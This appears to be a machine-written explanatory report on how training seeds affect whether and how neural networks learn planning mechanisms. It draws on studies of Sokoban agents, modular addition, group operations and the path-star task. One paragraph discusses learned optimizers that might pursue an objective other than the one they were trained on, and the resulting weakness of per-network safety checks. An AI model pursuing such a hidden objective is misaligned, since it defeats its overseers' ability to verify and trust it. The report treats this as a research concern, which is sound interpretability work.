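# How planning mechanisms in neural networks vary across training seeds

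## What a training seed changes and what counts as planning

A planning mechanism in a neural network is an internal computation that works out a course of action before the network outputs the first step. Researchers have reported signs of planning in networks that play chess and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can ruin a level. The designers gave these networks no planning procedure, so any planning they do developed during training. Training starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and gradually changes them to improve the outputs.

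Chance affects training at several points. Suppose a researcher trains a network to solve mazes, then trains a second one with the same code, supply of mazes, settings and number of steps, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Both networks end up solving nearly every maze. Do they both plan, and if so, do they plan in the same way?

The *training recipe* is everything the researcher held fixed: the architecture, the data source or environment, the objective, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the length of training. The *training seed* is the number that changed. A *training run* is one network trained from scratch with one training seed.

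### What the seed controls

A computer generates random numbers from a formula, and the seed is the formula's starting point, so the same seed gives the same sequence. According to *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), an ordinary training run uses these numbers to set the initial weights, order the training data, alter training examples, and apply dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, also uses them for exploration, the partly random choice of actions during training. It may also use them to choose the next level and the past experiences that go into an update. The Sokoban agent that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* chose each training action at random, with some actions more likely than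 others, so chance partly determined which pushes it experienced.

A seed does not control all the randomness in training. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the result. In the software library tested in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, researchers can't control this effect with a seed. They can only switch it off, which reduces speed by about 15%. The effect may not matter much. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes 24 retrainings of an image generator with every seed the same, and attributes the spread between ordinary runs to the intended random draws rather than to numerical noise.

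The meaning of "varying the seed" therefore depends on which random draws the code ties to that number, and this differs between papers. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), on models that take in both images and text, reports the spread over three seeds. The seed set the initial weights and dropout but did not control data shuffling, so all three runs went through the training examples in the same order. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied both the initial weights and the data across 45 new training runs of small language models. Their code shuffles documents before cutting them into training sequences, so the sequences themselves differ between seeds.

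Average performance often varies almost as much when only the initial weights or only the data order changes as when both do. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the standard deviation of a language model's loss (its prediction error) is 0.0082 when both vary, 0.0076 when only the weights vary and 0.0072 when only the order varies. Each figure comes from five models, too few to rank the two sources, but either one alone clearly produces most of the spread. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) uses much larger samples of image classifiers. Over 4,000 long runs, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.158% when only the initial weights varied and 0.160% when everything did. The gap was wider in short runs, at 0.38% against 0.45%.

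The spread therefore can't be divided neatly among its causes. In *The FID Lottery*, the noise added during training reproduced 77% of the full standard deviation by itself, the initial weights 67% and the data order 51%. Combining these as if the sources were independent (the square root of the summed squares) gives a total 14% above the observed spread, because the sources overlap. These figures also measure only variation in scores. Two networks with equal scores may still compute their answers differently, so a small effect of data order on loss does not justify ignoring data order in a study of planning.

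Many reinforcement learning programs set one global seed for both the agent and the environment. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of two architectures, one with an extra output head, that both run with seed 0. The larger network uses more random numbers to initialize its weights, so the environment starts from a different point in the random sequence and the two agents receive different observations despite having the same seed. Using separate seeds for the agent and the environment avoids this problem.

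Two training runs can diverge even when they start from the same weights. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents that began with identical weights but whose experiences diverged at once because early exploration is so random. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) paired runs that shared both their initial weights and their first batch of experience. Across ten such starting points, the correlation between the paired runs' results was very small.

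### Seeds that leave the trained network unchanged

Two other kinds of seed appear in the same papers, and neither involves retraining the network being studied. A *probe seed* is the seed used to train a probe, a tool for measuring an already trained network. Bush and colleagues trained each of their probes with five seeds, all on one agent, so their error bars measure variation across probes. Some of their captions use the phrase "five independent training runs", which could easily be mistaken for five agents.

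An *evaluation seed* fixes the test levels or the random draws used to test a trained network. If a researcher tests one trained maze network on 500 random mazes and then on another 500, the two scores will differ a little even though the weights have not changed. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of agents that play Atari games, introduces the term "seeded model" for a single trained agent to distinguish its variability between games from the variability of training. Agents usually explore only during training. The Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues always takes its highest-scoring action after training, but each episode still has a random time limit of between 115 and 120 steps.

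### Planning and stored reactions

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They consider an agent to be planning if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This report uses *planning* in the same sense.

The usual definition in reinforcement learning is stricter, requiring the agent to consult an explicit model of the environment before acting. MuZero, a game-playing system, does this by running a search over a learned model. Bush and colleagues wanted to study an agent without an explicit model, so they require only that it predict consequences in some way. Their definition is close to the one in classical AI, where planning is a search for actions that lead from the present state to a goal. It excludes "background planning", in which a model of the environment is used during training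 but not when the agent chooses an action.

Evaluation is the hardest part to establish. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish a plan that a network represents and acts on from search, which requires considering several candidate plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They studied the same kind of network as Bush and colleagues, the DRC, which computes several times before each move. They found strong evidence of a plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. Bush and colleagues concluded that their agent plans, but their evidence for evaluation is mostly examples in which the decoded plan runs into an obstacle and then changes. Studies of the same architecture can therefore reach different conclusions even when no one has varied the seed. When it is unclear whether a computation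 has all the parts of planning, *planning-like mechanism* is the safer term.

The rival explanation to planning is a stored reaction to a familiar pattern, and the two are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same move. Suppose an agent stands at a junction in a small maze. A straight corridor leads east to the exit in four squares, and a western corridor loops round to the same exit in twelve. A planning network forms both routes, predicts that both reach the exit and that the eastern one gets there sooner, and moves east. Another network also moves east, but only because it learned from thousands of training mazes to make that move when the exit is straight to the east.

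Suppose a wall now blocks the eastern corridor one square short of the exit. The planning network moves west because its eastward sequence ends at the wall. The other network still moves east, unless it has also stored a reaction to this arrangement. A network with enough stored reactions can pass many such tests without planning. Bush and colleagues raise this worry about the DRC, whose behaviour had looked like planning for years before anyone examined its internals.

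### Looking inside the network

Researchers who want to get past behaviour rely mostly on three techniques.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one concept from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. It computes a score *w*<sub>k</sub> · *g* for each possible answer *k*, where *g* is the list of activations and *w*<sub>k</sub> is a list of learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. In the maze, the concept might be the direction in which the agent will later leave a given square. If the probe does well on new mazes, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, unless the probe computes the answer itself. To check for this, Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the raw board, and these did far worse.

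A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. In tests on artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes beat chance by a wide margin even on a property that was random noise with respect to the network's task. In Sokoban, the probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained to read the agent's own future directions reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 72.3 out of 100, yet using it to edit the activations redirected the agent in only 7.1% of cases on average. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of such methods by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls it improper to conclude from a failed probe that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form too complicated for the probe to read.

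*Ablation* removes a component or replaces its activity with an uninformative value. If performance collapses, the network needed that component. Barez and colleagues measure this with a necessity score, 1 − (performance after ablation ÷ performance before). The reverse test measures sufficiency by ablating everything except the component and recording how much performance remains. Ablating a large component does more damage than ablating a small one, whatever their functions, so a fair test compares components of equal size. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in a Sokoban network with 59 channels suspected of carrying plans. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%.

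Ablation alone does not establish what a component does. A maze network that can no longer detect walls will stop solving mazes, whether or not it plans. If an ablation has no effect, a second pathway may have taken over the component's function.

Ablation is one kind of *causal intervention*, a change to activations or weights that tests whether behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. A more informative kind changes what a representation encodes. For example, a researcher might alter the activations at the maze junction so that the probe reads "west", then watch where the agent goes. If it goes west, and random edits of the same size do not have that effect, the representation influences the choice. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than that, because an edit can change several things at once or work through a route that the network does not normally use. Failed edits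 are even harder to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that some of theirs failed because they had changed the activations at one square while those at other squares still encoded the old plan.

### Whether a run plans, and how

Researchers can use these tools to ask two questions about a set of training runs. The first is whether a given run acquires planning at all. The *acquisition rate* is the share of training runs under one recipe that acquire a given ability or mechanism. If six out of ten maze networks plan, the rate is 60%. An average score can hide this rate, because ten networks that each solve 60% of mazes have the same average as six that solve every maze and four that solve none. The rate also depends on the test and the pass mark the researcher chooses.

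The other question is which planning mechanism a run acquires. Of the six networks that plan, some might work forward from the agent and others backward from the exit. The mechanisms could differ in this way even if all ten networks planned. Conversely, a recipe might produce planning in only one run out of five, but with the same mechanism every time.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, calls any system an "optimizer" if it searches internally for the options that score highest on an objective it represents explicitly. The paper points out that a trained network could be an optimizer with a different objective from the one its designers trained it on. If small accidents of training decide whether such a search appears or what it aims at, a safety check on one network is weak evidence about another trained with the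 same recipe. The forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* calls this sensitivity high path dependence. It argues that there is less reason to worry about differences between one laboratory's training and another's if the outcome is much the same whatever the accidents.

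## When two trained networks count as using the same mechanism

Suppose two maze networks, trained with different seeds, choose the same move in every maze they are given. Their outputs match, but they may follow different algorithms, meaning the steps used to choose a move. Even if they follow the same algorithm, they may differ in their representations, the patterns of activation that encode the quantities used in those steps. Networks that match in outputs, algorithm and representations will almost certainly still differ in their individual weights.

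A difference in weights is weak evidence of a different mechanism. A network's hidden units, those between its input and its output, have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the table of weights but not the output for any input. Nothing in training makes two seeds produce the same order. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes a more general case, in which a network mixes its hidden values in a reversible way and the next step undoes the mixing. The real disagreements are about algorithms and representations, and the best-studied example is a very simple task.

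### Adding on a clock face

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers *a* and *b*, each from 0 to *p* − 1, and must output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*. With *p* = 12, as on a clock face, 5 + 9 gives 2, the remainder when 14 is divided by 12. Networks that get every sum right give the same answers, so any difference between them is internal.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained small transformers on this task with *p* = 59 and described two algorithms. Both start by placing each number *a* on a circle at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, and *k* is a whole number, called the frequency, that sets the spacing between neighbours. Both end with a score, or logit, for each possible answer *c*, and the network outputs the answer with the highest logit.

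The *clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates. It uses the school identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and its partner for the sine. Its logits are

*Q*(clock) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead, which puts the result inside the circle, and then applies an absolute-value step. Its logits carry an extra factor that depends on the distance between the inputs:

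*Q*(pizza) = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

For 5 + 9 modulo 12 with *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart. The number 5 sits at 150°, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5), and 9 sits at 270°, with coordinates (0, −1). The clock computes a first coordinate of (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5 and a second of (−0.87 × −1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.87. That point lies at 60°, the position of 2. The logit for 2 is 1, and the logits for its neighbours, 1 and 3, are both 0.87.

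The pizza averages the same two points and gets (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210° and halfway out from the centre. This is directly opposite 30°, half the answer's angle of 60°. The average always lies on the line through the centre at half the answer's angle, but it can fall on either side of the centre. Taking absolute values removes this ambiguity because opposite points give the same result. In the simplest version that Zhong and colleagues give, the network computes |−0.43| − |−0.25| = 0.18, then does the same with the axes turned by 45° and gets 0.35. The point (0.18, 0.35) lies at about 63°, and the nearest number is again 2. The logit formula, which this construction approximates, gives 0.5 for the answer 2 and 0.43 for its neighbours, so the pizza's margin is half the clock's.

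The pizza algorithm fails on 5 + 11 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock face, so their average is the centre of the circle and every possible answer gets a logit of zero. The clock algorithm still gives the right answer, 4, a logit of 1. With *p* = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs get weak logits, and trained networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. A clock network cut down to three circles still got every sum right. The answers of the intact networks do not reveal this difference.

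### What decided between clock and pizza

The main experiments in this work varied the network's architecture. People often cite it as evidence that the seed can change a network's algorithm, and its abstract mentions initializations alongside hyperparameters. Zhong and colleagues first compared an ordinary transformer, which learned the clock algorithm, with one whose attention they had fixed at a constant, which learned the pizza algorithm. (Attention controls how much each position in a transformer draws on the others.) They then mixed the two designs, drawing an "attention rate" between 0 and 1 at random for each run. In further experiments they also varied the network's width from 32 to 512, or its depth up to four layers. Pizzas dominated at low attention rates and clocks at high ones, and the crossover came at a higher rate in wider networks.

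These results show that the choice of algorithm depends on the architecture and hyperparameters. They barely measure the effect of the seed, because each point is one run with its own settings. The best hint of a seed effect is in an appendix. Wider networks had kept using the pizza algorithm up to higher attention rates, so Zhong and colleagues tried a width of 1,024 with full attention and got a pizza "after several tries". They do not say how many tries it took, whether only the seed changed between them, or what the other runs learned.

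Many runs were neither clocks nor pizzas. Among one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy, only 34.31% had circular embeddings, and in deeper networks the share was between 6% and 12%. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. Yet *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" of modular-addition studies and cites Zhong and colleagues in support. The shares are low partly because embeddings counted as circular only if they had a circularity score of at least 99.5%. They also pool runs with different attention rates and widths, so they don't show how often any single training setup produces circular embeddings.

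### Group operations across seeds

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, varied only the seed. They used a wider family of tasks, in which a network learns to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One group, S<sub>5</sub>, consists of the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one and then the other.

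The algorithm they found assigns a matrix to each shuffle, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two shuffles. Mathematicians call this assignment a representation of the group, a different sense of the word from the one above. The network looks up the matrix for each input, multiplies the two, and gives the highest logit to the candidate answer that matches the product. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. Choosing a representation then means choosing a frequency, and the logits have the same form as the clock's.

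A group has several basic representations, and any of them can supply a circuit. Chughtai and colleagues trained 56 networks, using four seeds for each combination of seven groups and two architectures, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm but varied in which representations they learned. Across 50 further seeds on S<sub>5</sub>, with everything else fixed, networks most often learned two of the six available representations, a one-dimensional one that records whether a shuffle is odd or even and a particular four-dimensional one. Some runs learned others or more than two, and none learned the six-dimensional one. The order of learning also varied, although networks consistently learned the one-dimensional representation early. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for "weak universality", in which networks share general principles, and against "strong universality",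 in which they share specific features and circuits.

Other researchers have since disputed even the shared part. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Dashiell Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found a different algorithm, which sorts the shuffles into classes called cosets. More than one explanation can fit a single network, so a claim that all runs share an algorithm depends on having identified the algorithm correctly in each run.

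Differences between seeds can also be more superficial than they look. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained two-layer networks with 512 hidden units on addition modulo 23. In every run each unit ended up with a single frequency, which its initial weights determined. Together the units covered all 11 possible frequencies. In this setup, a new seed mostly changes which unit carries which frequency, which is close to relabelling the units. Transformers like those of Zhong and colleagues keep only a few frequencies, so a new seed can change which frequencies the network uses.

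### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. With the theorem, one can work out a sum modulo 12 from the same sum modulo 3 and modulo 4, because 3 and 4 share no factors and multiply to 12. For example, 5 + 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which narrows the answer to 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which narrows the answer to 2, 6 or 10, so the answer must be 2, the only number on both lists.

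Each list is a coset, here a set of numbers with the same remainder. A prime modulus such as 59 does not break down in this way, but a neuron with frequency *k* still responds most strongly to numbers that lie close together on its own circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. The network combines several frequencies by adding up their votes:

*h*(*c*) = Σ cos(*w*<sub>k</sub>(*c* − *a* − *b*)), summed over the frequencies the network has learned.

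Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, while at a wrong answer some may come close to 1 but the others lower the total. McCracken and colleagues proved that, for neurons of this kind, random frequencies are enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the rest if their number is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks grew at about that rate. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, all the architectures favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

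This account allows networks to implement the same algorithm differently. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a general method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that clock and pizza circuits may compute the features in very different ways.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers go further and argue that the clock as described does not occur in practice. They grouped the neurons in the first layer after attention by frequency. In both the constant-attention and the ordinary transformer, the activations of a group formed a flat disc, which is the shape you get by averaging two points on a circle. They found the same disc in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Only a network that received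 the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, produced a different shape, a torus.

They also trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. On this measure, the gap between the two kinds of transformer was roughly a tenth of the gap between the simple network that adds its inputs and the one that keeps them side by side. The two transformers still differed clearly on one of Zhong and colleagues' own measures, gradient symmetricity, which is a test of whether an output responds in the same way to changes in either input. The gap was 0.78, compared with 1.35 for the most dissimilar pair of architectures. Some neurons in the ordinary transformers also had a term that depends on *a* + *b*, the quantity a clock computes. The two designs therefore share the geometry of their first layer but differ in how their outputs depend on their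 inputs.

These runs also supply some of the evidence about seeds that was missing in 2023, because each architecture had one fixed set of hyperparameters. The ordinary transformers' scores on Zhong and colleagues' measures varied widely and overlapped with those of the constant-attention transformers. Evidently, the seed can move a network some way along the scale from pizza to clock even when it does not change the shape of the first layer.

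### Why a claim about seeds must name its level

Two networks can match at one level of description and differ at another. The S<sub>5</sub> networks show this if Chughtai and colleagues identified the algorithm correctly, and clocks and pizzas show it on either side's account. If it is also true that no single level is right for every purpose, then a claim that two seeds produced the same mechanism, or different ones, is incomplete unless it includes the level of description.

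The second premise is easier to dispute, but defining "mechanism" as the algorithm doesn't fix the level, because researchers use "algorithm" for different things. McCracken and colleagues point out that earlier work applied the word to what a circuit does with one frequency or one representation, whereas they apply it to the strategy of the whole network. Much of the disagreement about clocks and pizzas comes from this difference in usage.

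Sun and Toneva define two explanations as equivalent if, at a chosen level of abstraction, every network that implements one also implements the other. They argue that definitions without a chosen level give pathological results.

Any two networks that succeed at a task will count as using the same mechanism if the description is abstract enough. Sun and Toneva concede that, in the extreme case, any network fits a one-variable model that maps the input to the answer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if there are no limits on how activations are translated into the algorithm's variables. In its experiments, even networks with random, untrained weights scored almost perfectly on a standard matching test, so without such limits an untrained network would count as a planner.

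The objection holds when descriptions are unrestricted, but researchers can restrict them. A common rule allows only linear translations, as a linear probe does. Any such rule can be disputed, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks whose representations are plainly non-linear. Researchers can still choose a rule before looking at the networks and apply it to every seed.

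Once there is a rule for deciding whether two networks share a mechanism, an abstract description of that mechanism can turn out to be wrong. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates. They built 100 networks for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate, and scored the networks' internal similarity from 0 to 1. The average was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding, so the method distinguished the two groups even though the networks had nearly the same outputs.

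The Chinese remainder account passes a similar test. A network that had memorised all 3,481 sums modulo 59 would answer perfectly without any periodic neurons, so the account does not fit every successful network. It also made a falsifiable prediction about the number of frequencies. But unlike the pizza description, it does not predict that nearly opposite numbers will get weak logits, so predicting where a damaged network will fail requires the more detailed level of description.

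### Criteria for comparing planners

A useful description of a planning network is more detailed than "it solves the maze" but less detailed than a list of weights. When comparing networks at this level, one can ignore how the units are numbered and ask four questions, which apply equally to the Sokoban planner that researchers have examined in five training runs.

One maze network might store the direction in which the agent will leave each square, while another might store each square's distance from the exit. A probe for directions could succeed on both, since the best direction is the one in which the distance falls. Editing the activations would help to tell them apart. Changing one stored distance should affect the choice of move at several neighbouring squares, while changing one stored direction should alter the route only where it passes through that square.

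A network may extend a plan by adding steps forward from the agent, backward from the exit, or from both ends until they meet. If the network runs several rounds of computation before moving, a researcher can decode the plan after each round and see which squares fill in first.

*How does the network select one plan over another?* When two routes reach the exit, a network might compare their lengths or commit to whichever route it completes first. Both rules usually pick the same route, because shorter routes take fewer steps to complete. To tell which rule a network uses, a researcher could give the longer route a head start by writing part of it into the activations. A network that compares lengths should still take the shorter route.

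If two seeds supposedly share a mechanism, the description of that mechanism should predict the failures of both. The formula for the pizza algorithm, for example, predicts trouble with numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle. In a maze, if the network has time for only a few rounds of computation, building a path forward from the agent should fail when there are many branches near the agent, and building it backward from the exit should fail when there are many branches near the exit. Two seeds with the same solve rate could therefore fail on different mazes.

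## Whether a network learns to search at all: success rates across seeds

Planning mechanisms can be compared only between networks that learn to plan, and on some search tasks most training runs don't produce one. The clearest counts of successful runs come from the path-star task, a small graph puzzle that Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan introduced in 2024 to expose a weakness in how language models are usually trained.

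### One decision and many lookups

A path-star graph has several arms of equal length leaving a central node. The network receives the graph as a list of edges, plus a query naming the central node and the node at the end of one arm, the target. It must write out that arm from the centre to the target. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms of four nodes:

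- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from graph to graph. If the query is "from 4 to 7", the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. But the network receives the nine edges in random order, for example 2–7, 4–5, 1–3, 8–2, 10–6, 4–9, 5–10, 4–8, 9–1.

The only decision is at the centre, because each later node has only one edge leading outward. The three options there, 9, 8 and 5, look equally good. One way to choose is to work backward from 7 through the edges 2–7, 8–2 and 4–8. A network that can't link edges like this has to guess, and it will be right one time in three.

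Language models usually learn by *teacher forcing*, in which the network predicts each item from the correct earlier items, even if it would have got those wrong itself. When it is trained to predict 2, it already has the correct 8, so it only needs to look up the edge that starts with 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan called this lookup the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. They argued that the lookup uses up almost all the training signal, leaving one prediction per graph to teach the network to trace an arm. None of the three language models they tested beat chance, even with two arms of five nodes.

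Frydenlund reproduced the failure, but found that every run succeeded when networks had to write the arm backwards, from the target to the centre, because every step was then a one-edge lookup. Lookups on later steps can't fully explain the failure, though, because networks trained on the first step alone also failed every time.

### Eleven runs per setting

In early experiments on modified versions of the task, Frydenlund found that networks solved it "seemingly at random". He therefore trained 11 small transformers from scratch in each setting, using different seeds, and counted how many got at least 95% of their answers entirely right. They trained on two million graphs with arms of five nodes.

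The main experiments used decoder-only networks, the usual design for language models, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones. With the edges fully shuffled, none of them succeeded. Frydenlund then made the task easier by shuffling whole arms, so that the edges of each arm stayed together and in order. The number of successful runs out of 11 was:

| Setting | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
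|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges shuffled, query last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole arms shuffled, query last | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus one structured sample | 11 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Whole arms shuffled, query first | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

In percentages, the second row is 100%, 36%, 9% and 9%, and the third is 100%, 91%, 91% and 36%. A *structured sample* is an extra copy of a training graph with a different target. Because the same graph appears with two different answers, memorising accidental links between graphs and answers helps the network less.

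Someone who trained a single network on four arms would probably have concluded that the task was unlearnable. With the structured sample, they would probably have concluded the opposite. Frydenlund warns that 11 runs are too few for statistical significance. The gap between 4 successes and 1 could easily be luck, but the gap between 1 and 10 is hard to dismiss as luck.

The counts also depend on when training stops. Without the structured sample, every failed run had overfitted: it kept improving on its training graphs but stayed at chance on new ones. With the sample and five arms, six of the seven failed runs had not overfitted by the end of training, so some might have succeeded with more training.

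### What the successful runs may have learned

A network can solve the easier version without following any edges. If whole arms are shuffled, the list for the example might read 4–5, 5–10, 10–6, 4–8, 8–2, 2–7, 4–9, 9–1, 1–3. The target, 7, is at the end of the sixth edge. Every arm has three edges, so the first edge of the target's arm is always two places earlier, here 4–8. The network can find the target, jump back a fixed distance and copy the 8, without checking that 8 connects to 2 or 2 to 7.

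The 2024 paper describes this jump to explain why shuffling whole arms makes the task easier. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, calls it a "trivial solution" and stops using that kind of shuffle. The 17 successful runs in the second row of the earlier table may have traced arms, jumped back, or split between the two, and accuracy can't distinguish these cases. The table gives success rates on the task, but the share of runs that learned a search mechanism could be much lower, and might even be zero in a setting where all 11 runs succeeded.

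Success with fully shuffled edges is better evidence, because neither the order of the list nor the labels then carry any information about the arms. A network that is right on 95% of new graphs must be linking edges somehow. In the 2024 experiments, Frydenlund obtained such successes mostly from encoder-only networks, in which every position can use information from every other. Without structured samples, 4 of 11 runs succeeded with two arms and none succeeded with more. With one structured sample, the counts for two, three, four and five arms rose to 11, 5, 2 and 1. With more layers as well, they were 11, 11, 10 and 11.

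Even the successful seeds may not share a mechanism. Frydenlund described four algorithms that such a transformer could use on shuffled edges. One walks back from the target, another walks back from the ends of all the arms at once, a third works outward from the centre, and the fourth doubles the distance it covers at each step. The experiments did not determine which algorithm, if any, each successful seed had learned.

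### Which changes made success more reliable

The 2025 experiments again used decoder-only networks, with five seeds per setting and the same 95% criterion. The networks were trained on newly generated graphs throughout, so they could not memorise a fixed set. All 40 runs failed on the unmodified task with arms of five or seven nodes, and one did not even learn the one-edge lookup.

Frydenlund then interleaved the arms, so that each arm's edges stayed in order but were no longer adjacent. This rules out the fixed jump. A decoder-only network, which can pass information only forward through the list, still receives each arm's edges in the same order every time. With three arms of seven nodes, 3 of the 5 runs learned the task. A fourth did better than chance without reaching 95%, and the fifth stayed at chance.

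According to the paper, graph generation was the only source of randomness in this experiment. If that means all five networks started from identical weights, then the differences in the graphs they saw were enough to determine whether a run succeeded. The remark might only mean that nothing else added noise during training, in which case the starting weights would have differed too.

Several other changes worked with fully shuffled edges. The table shows how many of five runs succeeded with arms of seven nodes:

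| Change to the task or training | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interleaved arms, edges in order | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiding random parts of the correct prefix | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Naming a random node of the arm as the target | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Training mostly on branching trees | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Ranking all the remaining nodes of the arm | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

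Hiding part of the prefix stops the network from relying on the one-edge lookup, so it must sometimes link two or more edges. Random targets mix in easy cases, where the target is only a step or two from the centre. The trees contain smaller versions of the same choice. In the last row, the network learns at each position to predict the next node and to rank all the nodes still to come. Frydenlund argues that all the changes made with fully shuffled edges help by giving the network practice on shorter pieces of the problem. Interleaving instead helps by removing the difficulty of edges that arrive in either order.

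Ranking was the most reliable change. *Multi-token prediction*, which trains a network to predict several future items at once, seems to help for similar reasons. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that it beat ordinary training on star graphs and on binary trees designed so that the one-edge lookup provides no information.

None of Frydenlund's changes kept working as the graphs grew. On graphs with five arms of twelve nodes each, the success rate with ranking depends on the threshold for success, because none of the five runs reached 95% accuracy but all five beat chance by more than ten percentage points.

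The random-target results show how easily a few runs could mislead. With arms of five nodes, 16 of 20 runs succeeded under the new conditions. Only 3 of 20 succeeded under conditions closer to those of Bachmann and Nagarajan, with a fixed set of training graphs, a larger pool of labels and the query last. Another group had tried the same idea and reported that it failed. Frydenlund suggests that such a negative result would be easy to get, especially without several seeds.

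He also doubts that planning is what makes the task hard. In one experiment, networks had to write down the first and last node of every arm before answering, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Networks that failed could often list the first nodes correctly but not match them with the right last nodes. They had trouble reconstructing the arms from the edges, even though following an arm outward involves no choice.

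Success might not require much planning either. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that one can solve the task by searching over the arms, or simply by following the only path back from the target and reversing it. The second method forms one sequence and has no alternatives to evaluate, so under Bush and colleagues' definition it would be at most a planning-like mechanism.

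### Path merging

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) counted successful seeds and identified an algorithm, but in different networks. Their task uses more varied graphs, with one-way connections and no loops. Given a start and a goal, the network outputs the next node on a path between them. They measure a graph's difficulty by its *lookahead*, the number of steps the network must search to find the goal.

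They designed the training data to avoid shortcuts. In their "balanced" graphs, the wrong branches are at least as long as the right one, so the network can't find the answer by comparing lengths. Extra nodes and connections stop it from identifying the start or the goal by counting edges. Lookaheads are spread evenly, so hard cases are as common as easy ones.

The algorithm they found, *path merging*, stores with each node a set of nodes reachable from it. If a graph contains the path A → B → C → D → E, for example, the set stored with A can include B, C, D and E.

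1. In the first round, each node adds its immediate successor. A now stores {A, B}, B stores {B, C}, C stores {C, D} and D stores {D, E}.
2. In the second round, each node merges its set with the set of a node at the edge of its own. A merges with B and stores {A, B, C}, while C merges with D and stores {C, D, E}.
3. In the third round, A merges with C and stores all five nodes. The network has now established that E can be reached from A.

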